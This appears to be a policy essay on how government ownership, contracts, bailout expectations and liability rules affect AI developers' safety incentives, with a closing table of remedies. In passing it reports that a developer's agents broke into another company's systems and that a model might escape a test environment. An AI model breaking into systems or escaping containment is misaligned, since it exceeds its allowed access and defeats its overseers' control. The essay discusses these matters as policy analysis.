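A government stake can soften a developer's budget constraint because the state loses money when the company fails. Suppose a developer needs $30 billion to survive and would be worth $400 billion afterwards. A government with 5% of the shares would be protecting $20 billion, so the stake alone wouldn't justify paying the whole $30 billion. With 10% it would be protecting $40 billion, which is more than the rescue would cost. Private investors would normally supply the $30 billion to such a valuable company, so the stake matters mainly in a panic, when they won't.

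The political loss could be larger. If the fund paid citizens, millions of voters would notice when a developer failed. A stake would also make regulation more expensive for the government. If officials delayed a dangerous model and the developer's value fell by $100 billion, a government with a 5% stake would lose $5 billion.

If every leading developer contributed a stake, as OpenAI has suggested, the government would have less reason to save any one of them. If OpenAI failed and its customers moved to Anthropic, the government's gain on its Anthropic stake would offset some of its loss on OpenAI. The government would have more reason to intervene if all the developers got into trouble at once.

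Depending on its terms, a stake can also harden the constraint if the state uses it to inspect the accounts, replace managers or refuse more money. In August 2025 the government acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using money it had already promised Intel in other forms. It took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so it gained an interest in Intel's success but little control. It also received the right to buy more shares cheaply if Intel gave up majority ownership of its chip factories, which makes a sale of that business less attractive. Trump told TIME that the stake had made the government about $60 billion, a gain large enough that officials have a reason to protect it.

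*Government Ownership and the Cost of Debt* (Borisova, Fotak and colleagues, 2015) found that publicly traded companies with government shareholders generally paid more interest on their bonds than other companies did. Lenders probably feared that the state would put political aims ahead of repayment. During financial crises, companies with government shareholders paid less than others, which suggests that lenders expected the state to help them. A government stake in an AI developer might therefore look harmless for years and soften the developer's budget constraint only in a financial crisis.

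### What lenders and investors seem to expect

Bond yields would be the best evidence of whether investors expect a rescue, as they were for banks. OpenAI had no bond yields to examine in June 2026 because it had no debt, according to *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026). It had also spent only $46 million on buildings and equipment in a quarter, because other companies build its data centers.

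Some of those companies do borrow, and their lenders have worried about OpenAI. In September 2025, after OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing power from Oracle, the rating agency Moody's warned about Oracle's dependence on a few AI customers. By early December, investors paid about 1.3% a year to insure Oracle's debt against default, the most since 2009. Investors would have had less to fear if they had thought the state would pay OpenAI's bills. But Oracle was also borrowing heavily itself, a government could rescue OpenAI without honoring the Oracle contract, and the evidence is a year old.

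Rating agencies give a company a higher rating when they expect a government to support it, usually because the state owns or controls the company. After the US government bought a stake in Intel, Fitch said the stake did not fundamentally improve Intel's credit. Fitch would presumably conclude the same about a 5% government stake in OpenAI.

OpenAI's slow fundraising in late 2026 also suggests that investors were not sure of state support, since investors who were sure should have been easier to persuade. But even those expecting a rescue might have balked at the reported $1.25 trillion valuation, because a rescue that saves a company rarely protects its share price.

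Campaigners have urged politicians to decide in advance against a rescue (Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis, *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, 2026; Sherer, *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*; Revolving Door Project, *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout*, 2026). Their concern shows that a request for help is plausible, but it is little evidence of whether a developer's board expects to receive it.

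### Easy to replace or too big to fail

Albergotti agrees with Sacks that a failed developer would be replaced. He sees a technology company as a group of talented people, and says failure "usefully scatters" them to better employers.

This is a good argument against saving a particular company, provided its rivals are healthy. They might not be if the company failed because demand for AI, or investors' willingness to fund it, had fallen across the industry. Moving every customer at once would also require spare computing power, although some of the failed developer's data centers could supply it.

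Leicht accepts much of this but thinks OpenAI could still gain from looking too big to fail. It gave that impression because the stock market had come to depend on enthusiasm for AI, OpenAI's deals gave many companies and foreign governments an interest in its survival, and politicians increasingly saw AI as a strategic resource. The impression might make officials hesitate to withdraw other kinds of support and make investors feel safer signing contracts. In his view, OpenAI mainly wanted these benefits rather than an actual bailout.

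If he is right, OpenAI could have profited from other people's belief that it would be rescued, even if its own managers expected no rescue. Its budget constraint would then be hard under Kornai's definition, but market discipline would still be weaker than it should be.

Leicht doubts that a bailout would happen. The carmakers got help in 2008 and 2009 partly because they employed many people in politically important Michigan, whereas OpenAI employs few people, mostly in California. Lockheed mattered to the military, and a developer could claim the same, but a crash would make people doubt AI's importance. AI is also unpopular with voters. Other companies could use most of the chips, buildings and staff, and many of the promised data centers don't exist yet, so less would go to waste than if a car factory closed.

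The journalist Shakeel Hashim, whom Albergotti quotes, gives the strongest reason to doubt these predictions. If politicians really believe that the United States must do whatever it takes to beat China in AI, they will naturally conclude that a failing developer should get public money. But they would only need to save its models and teams, which the government could do through a bankruptcy like General Motors' while the shareholders lost everything.

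On this evidence, a developer's owners have little reason to count on a rescue. The developer's lenders and suppliers have somewhat more reason to, because they could benefit from any plan that kept the data centers running.

### Propped-up companies in Japan

Keeping a failing developer alive would also affect its healthy rivals. After Japanese share and land prices collapsed in the early 1990s, many companies could no longer repay their banks. The banks often kept lending to them at very low rates, because admitting the losses would have left the banks short of capital. *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan* (Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap, 2008) classifies a borrower as a "zombie" if it paid less interest than the calculated minimum for a company with its debts. By the early 2000s, about 30% of the publicly traded companies in the study met this definition.

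Healthy companies in industries with more zombies invested less and hired fewer people. The zombies kept workers and customers they would otherwise have lost, which held wages up and prices down for other companies. New companies had to be unusually productive to survive, so fewer of them entered.

Caballero and colleagues found that healthy companies' lead over zombies in investment and hiring shrank as the number of zombies grew. This is easier to explain if the zombies were holding the healthy companies back. A slump could have produced both the zombies and the low investment, but it should have widened that lead by hurting weak companies most.

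An AI developer might suffer more from a subsidized rival than these averages suggest, because chips and experienced researchers are scarce. Suppose a healthy developer has $30 billion in annual sales and earns $10 billion in profit. If a subsidized rival forces it to cut prices by 10%, its profit falls by $3 billion, or 30%. In the safety model, if its continuation value also falls by 30%, from $100 billion to $70 billion, its risk of causing a disaster rises from 2% to 2.9%.

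Japan's zombie firms were mostly in industries with weak demand. If demand for AI kept growing as fast as it did in 2026, the market could support both a subsidized developer and its rivals. A rescue would do more damage in a long slump, which is also when a developer is most likely to ask for one. Private money can do the same damage, as it did in Japan, if cloud companies keep giving a developer easier terms to avoid admitting that they built too many data centers.

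### Whether failure would reduce the danger

When a frontier developer closes, its models still exist as files that a buyer can run the same day, whereas a closed car factory makes no more cars. The developer's researchers take what they know to other companies, and its data centers become available to new tenants. The price of computing power would probably fall, so other developers could afford to train more models.

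A developer's failure could still make the remaining companies more careful by reducing competition. In the safety model, if five developers each lose a billion dollars in sales for every billion they spend on safety, each accepts a 4% risk of disaster, for a total of 20 percentage points. If one closes and the other four lose only half as much from a delay, each accepts a 3% risk, and the total falls to 12 points. If a new company then buys the failed developer's models and competes just as hard, the total returns to 20 points.

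The consequences would also depend on which company failed. Investors abandon developers that lose money, and the most careful developer could be one of them if testing delays its models. Its safety researchers might be useful elsewhere, but a less careful company could buy its best model.

The months before a failure may be the riskiest. Owners close to bankruptcy have reason to gamble, as explained earlier, and a developer with three months of cash can't wait six months for a thorough safety test of the model that is supposed to save it. It could also cut its safety staff, whose absence customers won't notice at first, or sell model access to buyers it would once have refused.

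Security could also suffer, because a company whose engineers are leaving is easier to steal from, and a thief needs to copy a model only once. An orderly sale while the developer still had cash would avoid some of this, but owners who hope for a rescue have a reason to delay it.

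## Ways to keep government money from protecting reckless developers

A government that buys from AI developers can make them more careful by lowering the chance that it would rescue them, or by making them lose more if they are careless. Most of the remedies below would also make it easier for a developer to go out of business, but some could keep a careless one in business.

### Paying for safety work before a disaster

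In the safety model, a developer worth $100 billion that expects a 50% chance of rescue spends $3.2 billion on safety and accepts a 4% risk of disaster. Cutting the risk to 2% would cost another $1.39 billion but save the developer only $1 billion on average. An agency could make up the difference by offering about $390 million in extra profit if the developer's safety work passed an audit.

If the developer instead lost the same $390 million only after a disaster, the risk would fall only from 4% to about 3.97%. A disaster is unlikely, so a penalty that depends on one has to be enormous to matter, whereas the developer knows the audit will happen. A small customer can therefore influence a large developer much more by paying for audited work than by threatening to leave after a disaster. But $390 million is more than three-quarters of the public-sector revenue that Anthropic expected for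 2026, and agencies would have to offer that full amount as profit. If auditors recognized careless work only half the time, agencies would have to offer twice as much.

The contract would need to give auditors access to models still in testing, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before the company had sold them. It would also need to require the developer to report incidents, with penalties that don't make hiding incidents profitable. Suppose a developer loses $10 million for each incident it reports, and outsiders discover a quarter of the incidents it hides. Hiding incidents then saves money on average unless the penalty for each one discovered is above $40 million. To encourage reporting, US aviation regulators usually waive penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations.

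Audits can fail when the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired the auditors who measured their pollution, many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were above it. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment that randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid those auditors from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck their work. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. An agency could assign and pay AI auditors in the same way, but rechecking their work would be harder, because nobody can measure a model's danger as directly as smoke from a chimney.

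### What agencies and the White House require

The General Services Administration (GSA) finished a standard AI clause for its contracts in late September 2026. The clause requires a supplier to tell the agency within seven days if a change to its model materially weakens the safety guardrails, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The government may run its own automated tests for safety, bias and truthfulness, and may stop using the model at any time. The clause took effect on October 19 and gives a supplier 72 hours to report a material violation, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

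These contractual duties mainly concern government data and the product an agency has bought, so a model's escape from a developer's test environment would probably not trigger them. The clause applies to purchases through GSA, not to the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with frontier developers.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more of the danger. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that under the accord, each frontier developer should monitor its models during training and after release, and keep them from breaking into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, an outside auditor should also assess them, and an independent board committee should oversee both.

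The accord originally had no dates. After a meeting in early December, the companies agreed that by December 31 they would set up the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They also agreed to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, and to aim for a first meeting of the board committee by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December deadline long before anyone learned whether its controls worked.

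Federal contracts don't appear to depend on any of this. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that the accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it, although Trump called it "morally binding". A developer could presumably break every promise in the accord and keep its federal customers. Will's account of the GSA clause mentions no outside auditor.

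An agency could change that by copying the promises into its contracts. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly lies about meeting an important contract condition can owe three times the government's loss, and an employee who exposes the lie can receive a share of the money recovered. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that if the government keeps paying in full after it learns of a violation, that is strong evidence the condition wasn't important. An agency that overlooked violations because it needed the model would therefore weaken its legal case against the developer.

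### Conditions that demand less caution

Government money can also make developers less cautious. In the safety model, a developer with no hope of rescue accepts a 2% risk. An agency could get it to accept 4% by offering about $610 million in extra profit for, say, an earlier release. The developer would be slightly better off, but the risk to outsiders would double.

GSA came close to writing such a condition. Its March draft clause gave the government a license to use a model for any lawful purpose and barred the model from refusing requests because of the supplier's own policies (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* connects the draft with the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The law firm Ward & Berry objected in *Navigating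 the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause* that the ban on refusals could override safety guardrails.

GSA dropped both terms in June after suppliers objected, so public comment worked as a check. It is a weaker check on Pentagon agreements, because outsiders often see their terms only after a lawsuit. GSA's change may not be permanent. The final clause overrides any supplier policy that conflicts with it, so if GSA restored the ban, developers could not rely on their own terms of use.

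The same officials may also oversee both kinds of condition. Stan lists Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator in the Anthropic dispute, as a vice chair of the task force that negotiated the accord's deadlines. As a safeguard, a separate body could set the safety tests, and the buying agency could be allowed to add requirements but not waive any.

### Keeping a second supplier ready

An agency can more easily refuse to rescue a developer that it can replace. In an earlier example, an agency would lose $40 million by switching suppliers, so it preferred to pay $30 million to rescue its existing one. Suppose the agency had spent $5 million in advance on standard connections between its software and the models, and on regular tests of a second model. If that halved its switching costs to $20 million, the agency would switch rather than pay for the rescue, and the first developer's managers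 would know this.

The terms that make this possible are fairly ordinary. *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, another Wiley alert, reports that the March draft required open data formats and standard interfaces to prevent "vendor lock-in". According to Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, the final clause requires suppliers to notify the buyer before they change a model and to let the buyer access and test its successor. Zava recommends similar terms to private companies and advises them to keep a backup system ready. Agencies could use the same tests to compare a developer's next model with a rival's.

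The US Air Force did something similar with jet engines. It was unhappy with the reliability of Pratt & Whitney's engine for its F-15 and F-16 fighters, so it paid General Electric to develop an alternative. From 1984 it divided its orders between the two companies each year. Both then offered better warranties, and Pratt & Whitney improved its engine. The Pentagon later paid for a second engine for the F-35 too, but canceled it in 2011 to save money. Budget officials are often tempted to cut a second supplier because it looks wasteful while the first one performs well.

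Two suppliers may also fail together, leaving the agency with no replacement ready, if both rent computing power from the same cloud company or lose their investors in the same slump. And an agency that can switch suppliers easily can drop a developer for being too cautious, as the Pentagon did when it moved most of its AI work off Claude.

### Shorter contracts and the right to suspend

Shorter contracts give an agency more chances to leave a careless developer, but they make a developer's revenue less certain. Developers and their investors can reasonably object that this uncertainty discourages spending on safety work that is slow to produce benefits.

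Suppose a developer is considering building a secure test facility for the models it supplies to a government agency. The facility costs $50 million and saves the developer $15 million each year the agency remains a customer. Under a five-year contract it saves $75 million, so it is worth building. If the agency instead signs for one year and has an even chance of renewing each year after that, the expected saving over five years is about $29 million, and the developer doesn't build it.

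A long contract that the agency can suspend for specific safety failures avoids much of this problem. The developer can count on the revenue if it is careful, so it has a reason to invest and something to lose. In the safety model, a company accepts a 1% risk of disaster if government contracts double its value to $200 billion and end only after a disaster. If the agency might also cancel for unrelated reasons, making the contracts worth half as much, the risk rises to 1.33%. That is still lower than the 2% the company accepts if the contracts continue whatever it does.

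GSA's clause moved in the opposite direction as the agency revised it. According to Will, the June draft let the government suspend a model until the supplier had fixed the problem, while the final version lets it suspend use at any time. A developer that can lose its revenue for any reason learns little about how careful it has to be. The June draft also required the government to give written notice and time to fix a problem before ending a contract for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

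Another GSA term limits what a careless supplier can lose. If the government ends an order because of the supplier's conduct, the supplier's liability for the cost of removing the system can't exceed 25% of the order's value. If removal cost $6 million on a $10 million order, the agency could recover at most $2.5 million and would have to pay the other $3.5 million. That gives the agency a reason to keep the system.

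Officials also have to use the right to suspend. The Air Force suspended Boeing's launch units when it had another rocket available, but the Pentagon did not suspend Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes. A rule that automatically started a review after certain incidents, and required officials to publish their reasons for continuing to buy, would make inaction harder, though officials could still decide that they had no alternative.

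### Closing a developer while its services continue

The strongest case for rescuing a failing developer is that hospitals and agencies would otherwise suddenly lose a service they depend on, or that thieves might copy its models as it collapsed. A wind-down plan would deal with both problems without bailing out the owners.

US law has required the largest banks to write such plans, often called living wills, since the financial crisis. In 2016 regulators rejected the plans of five of the eight largest American banks, and later barred Wells Fargo from some kinds of expansion until it had improved its plan. Large banks must also issue debt that regulators can wipe out or turn into shares, so lenders pay for a failure before the public does. The research on borrowing costs showed that lenders came to think rescues less likely after these reforms. However, the Swiss government still set aside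 its prepared plan for Credit Suisse in 2023.

British energy law offers an example outside banking. When the household supplier Bulb failed in 2021, a court appointed administrators to run it, and more than 1.5 million customers kept their gas and electricity while the shareholders lost their investment. The government lent the administrators money to buy energy until a rival took over the customers a year later. Official forecasters once expected this to cost £6.5 billion, but the government later recovered most of the loan. A plan can therefore remove the owners' reason to expect a rescue and still leave taxpayers with a large temporary bill.

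A developer could pay for its own wind-down in advance. Suppose it spends $4 billion a month, but needs only $200 million of that to serve hospitals, agencies and other essential users, and $20 million to guard its models. Six months of essential services and security would cost $1.32 billion, while keeping the whole company going would cost $24 billion. If the developer had already put $1.32 billion in a trust that its creditors couldn't touch, officials would have much less reason to provide the $24 billion.

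The plan would also need a commitment from the cloud provider to keep running the models if someone paid the bills, and bonuses for security staff who stayed. It would limit who could buy the models, for instance to companies that passed the same security checks. It would have to start while the developer still had money, perhaps when its cash fell below six months of spending, because owners who expect to lose everything have a strong incentive to delay.

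Bank plans are a poor guide to what should happen after a disaster, because depositors always want their money back, whereas keeping a developer's model running could be dangerous if it had caused the disaster. A developer's plan would need to specify who could switch the model off and how essential users would move to another. It would also have to let ordinary lenders take losses. Otherwise, cheap credit would encourage the developer to take the same risks that guaranteed banks did.

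### Promises not to rescue

A government could also announce that it won't pay for a rescue. If developers believed it, this would reduce the rescue probability without new contracts or audits.

They have reason to doubt it. Suppose that in a crisis a developer's failure would cost the country $50 billion, while a rescue would cost $20 billion. A president who had promised to refuse a rescue would save the country $30 billion by breaking the promise, and so would keep it only if breaking it did more damage than that to the government's credibility or the president's career. The bank in Dewatripont and Maskin's model faces the same temptation when it considers a second loan.

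Putting the promise into law makes it harder to break, but Congress can change the law. In 2008 the Treasury used an emergency fund to guarantee money-market funds, a kind of investment that many people treat like a bank account. Congress then banned the Treasury from using the emergency fund this way again, but suspended the ban when the pandemic hit markets in 2020.

Refusing bailouts has sometimes worked. In the early 1840s, eight American states and the territory of Florida defaulted on debts they had taken on largely to fund canals, railroads and banks. Congress declined to take over the debts, and many states then wrote borrowing limits into their constitutions. The refusal was believable because Congress had let the states default. A government that has never let a large AI developer fail has no comparable example to make its refusal believable.

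### Plans for an AI crash

Three organizations have published proposals to keep public money from saving AI companies. The most detailed, *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) from Vanderbilt University, argues that Congress should prepare its response before a crash. Congress wrote its banking reforms in a hurry after 2008. Despite those reforms, regulators protected Silicon Valley Bank's depositors in 2023, although the bank was not on the list of institutions whose failure would threaten the financial system.

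Ramzanali thinks Congress should not bail out AI companies, related technology companies or the financial firms exposed to them. If the government did provide relief, the public should get something of similar value in return, such as shares. This position may be more believable than a flat refusal, because owners would know what they would give up in a rescue. But the government's stake could soften the company's budget constraint in the next crisis.

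Several of Ramzanali's other proposals would make a rescue less tempting. He worries that chip and cloud companies invest in developers, which then use the money to buy chips and computing power from them. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer that spends it all on the chipmaker's chips. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer, so officials would have two companies to worry about. Ramzanali would ban such investments if they turned out to be a main cause of a crash, but a ban imposed after a crash would come too late to change what the companies had expected.

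He also proposes separating the companies that build models from those that own data centers. That would help in a case like SpaceX's, where officials might save a whole company to protect one part of it. It would help less where separate companies depend on each other through contracts, as Oracle and OpenAI do.

Ramzanali would turn abandoned data centers into a public cloud for researchers and agencies. But suppose private buyers would pay $3 billion for a data center that cost $10 billion. If the government paid $6 billion, the data center's lenders would recover twice as much, and lenders who expected that would charge less interest on loans for the next risky data center. The government would avoid this by buying at auction and paying no more than other bidders.

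His warning that investment has run far ahead of revenue is partly out of date. He compared trillions of dollars of planned spending with the $4 billion that Anthropic earned in 2025, but the company took in more than four times as much in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The interlocking debts he describes have kept growing, though. Myers West, who leads the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, gives similar reasons for stricter financial oversight in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*. She told a Senate committee that a bailout of the industry was "arguably already underway", but ordinary subsidies are not a bailout in Kornai's sense.

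Sherer, of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, argues that the AI boom increasingly looks like a speculative bubble and that politicians should prepare now to resist demands for a bailout. The Revolving Door Project, which monitors business influence on government, went further in November 2026 by renewing its call for Democrats to rule out public money for the industry under any circumstances. Politicians who took that literally might also refuse to finance an orderly bankruptcy in which the owners lost everything, leaving nobody to pay for guarding the models.

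People who want the state to secure national AI capacity can accept much of this, because a state can own data centers, or buy a failed developer's models, without protecting the developer's shareholders. Sam Altman wrote in a November 2025 post that OpenAI should be allowed to fail. He also wrote there that a national reserve of computing power made sense, provided that it served the government and not private companies.

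Their stronger reply is that a promise never to help would be hard to believe from a country with few developers. David Sacks could say that others would take a failed American company's place, but the French government could not easily say that about Mistral. If Mistral's staff left for American companies, France might lose a capacity it could not buy back. France could instead promise to keep the team and the models together under new owners, which would protect that capacity and still give the existing owners a reason to be careful.

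### Indemnities and limits on liability

A government can also protect a developer in advance by agreeing to pay for harm the developer causes. Public Law 85-804, which Congress passed in 1958, lets US defense agencies and some others indemnify contractors for unusually hazardous work. The government then pays injured outsiders' claims that the contractor's insurance doesn't cover. In the late 1990s, the Army used this power to protect the only American maker of anthrax vaccine.

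Such an indemnity works like a rescue promised in the company's contract. Suppose a disaster would cost a developer its entire value of $100 billion, half of it through lawsuits. An indemnity covering the lawsuits would leave the developer with $50 billion at stake and raise its risk of disaster from 2% to 4%. If the developer had to pay the first $20 billion of claims itself, the risk would be about 2.9%. The standard terms exclude willful misconduct and bad faith by the contractor's senior officials, but they can cover ordinary carelessness.

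Without an indemnity, though, a careful company might refuse useful but dangerous work and leave it to a company with less to lose. Victims might also go unpaid, because no developer could cover hundreds of billions of dollars in damages. A government could pay the victims without protecting the company's owners if it then recovered as much as possible from the company.

The same law also lets agencies rescue a company more directly. If losses threaten a supplier that is essential to national defense, an agency can amend a contract in the supplier's favor and get nothing in return. The Pentagon used this power to rewrite Lockheed's C-5A contract in 1971. Congress has since required agencies to notify it before making very large commitments of this kind. An AI developer with classified contracts could hope for similar treatment, so lawmakers who wanted to rule out a bailout would have to restrict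 this power as well as refuse new money.

The Price-Anderson Act caps the liability of nuclear operators but still leaves them some reason to be careful. Each American reactor site has about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every reactor in the country must contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion, and Congress decides what to do about any damage beyond that. Because owners pay for each other's accidents, they have a reason to monitor each other's safety. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the industry set up its own inspection body, whose ratings affect what owners pay for some of their insurance.

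Frontier developers could share liability in the same way. Because there are only a handful of them, each would pay a noticeable part of a rival's damages and could probably judge the rival's precautions better than an ordinary insurer. But they might also use inspections of each other to learn secrets or keep new companies out. A second feature of the nuclear system would be easier to copy. Since 1988, the Department of Energy has been able to fine the contractors it indemnifies when they break nuclear safety rules, even if no accident has happened.

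The table gives each remedy's likely effect on how careful developers are and on whether a failing developer closes. These effects are judgments based on the models and examples above, because most of the remedies are untested on AI developers.

| Remedy | Effect on care | Effect on exit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment for audited safety work | Raises it if auditors are independent and can recognize careful work | Small; may help a careful developer survive |
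| Payment for fewer refusals or faster release | Lowers it | Small; may push out a cautious developer |
| Second supplier and portable systems | Raises it if agencies leave careless developers; lowers it if they leave cautious ones | Makes closure easier |
| Shorter contracts | Unclear: agencies can leave sooner, but developers invest less | Makes closure easier |
| Suspension for specific safety failures | Raises it if officials use the power | Small unless the developer depends on government revenue |
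| Wind-down plan | Raises it if owners and lenders expect losses | Makes closure much easier |
| Promise not to rescue | Raises it if developers believe the promise, but those close to failure may gamble | Makes closure more likely if officials keep the promise |
| Relief in return for shares | Depends on how much the old owners lose | Makes closure less likely |
| Ban on circular investment | Small | Makes closure easier because fewer other companies suffer |
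| Indemnity | Lowers it, though less if the developer pays the first losses and can be fined | Makes closure after a disaster less likely |
| Shared liability among developers | Raises it if they can inspect one another | One disaster could weaken several companies at once |
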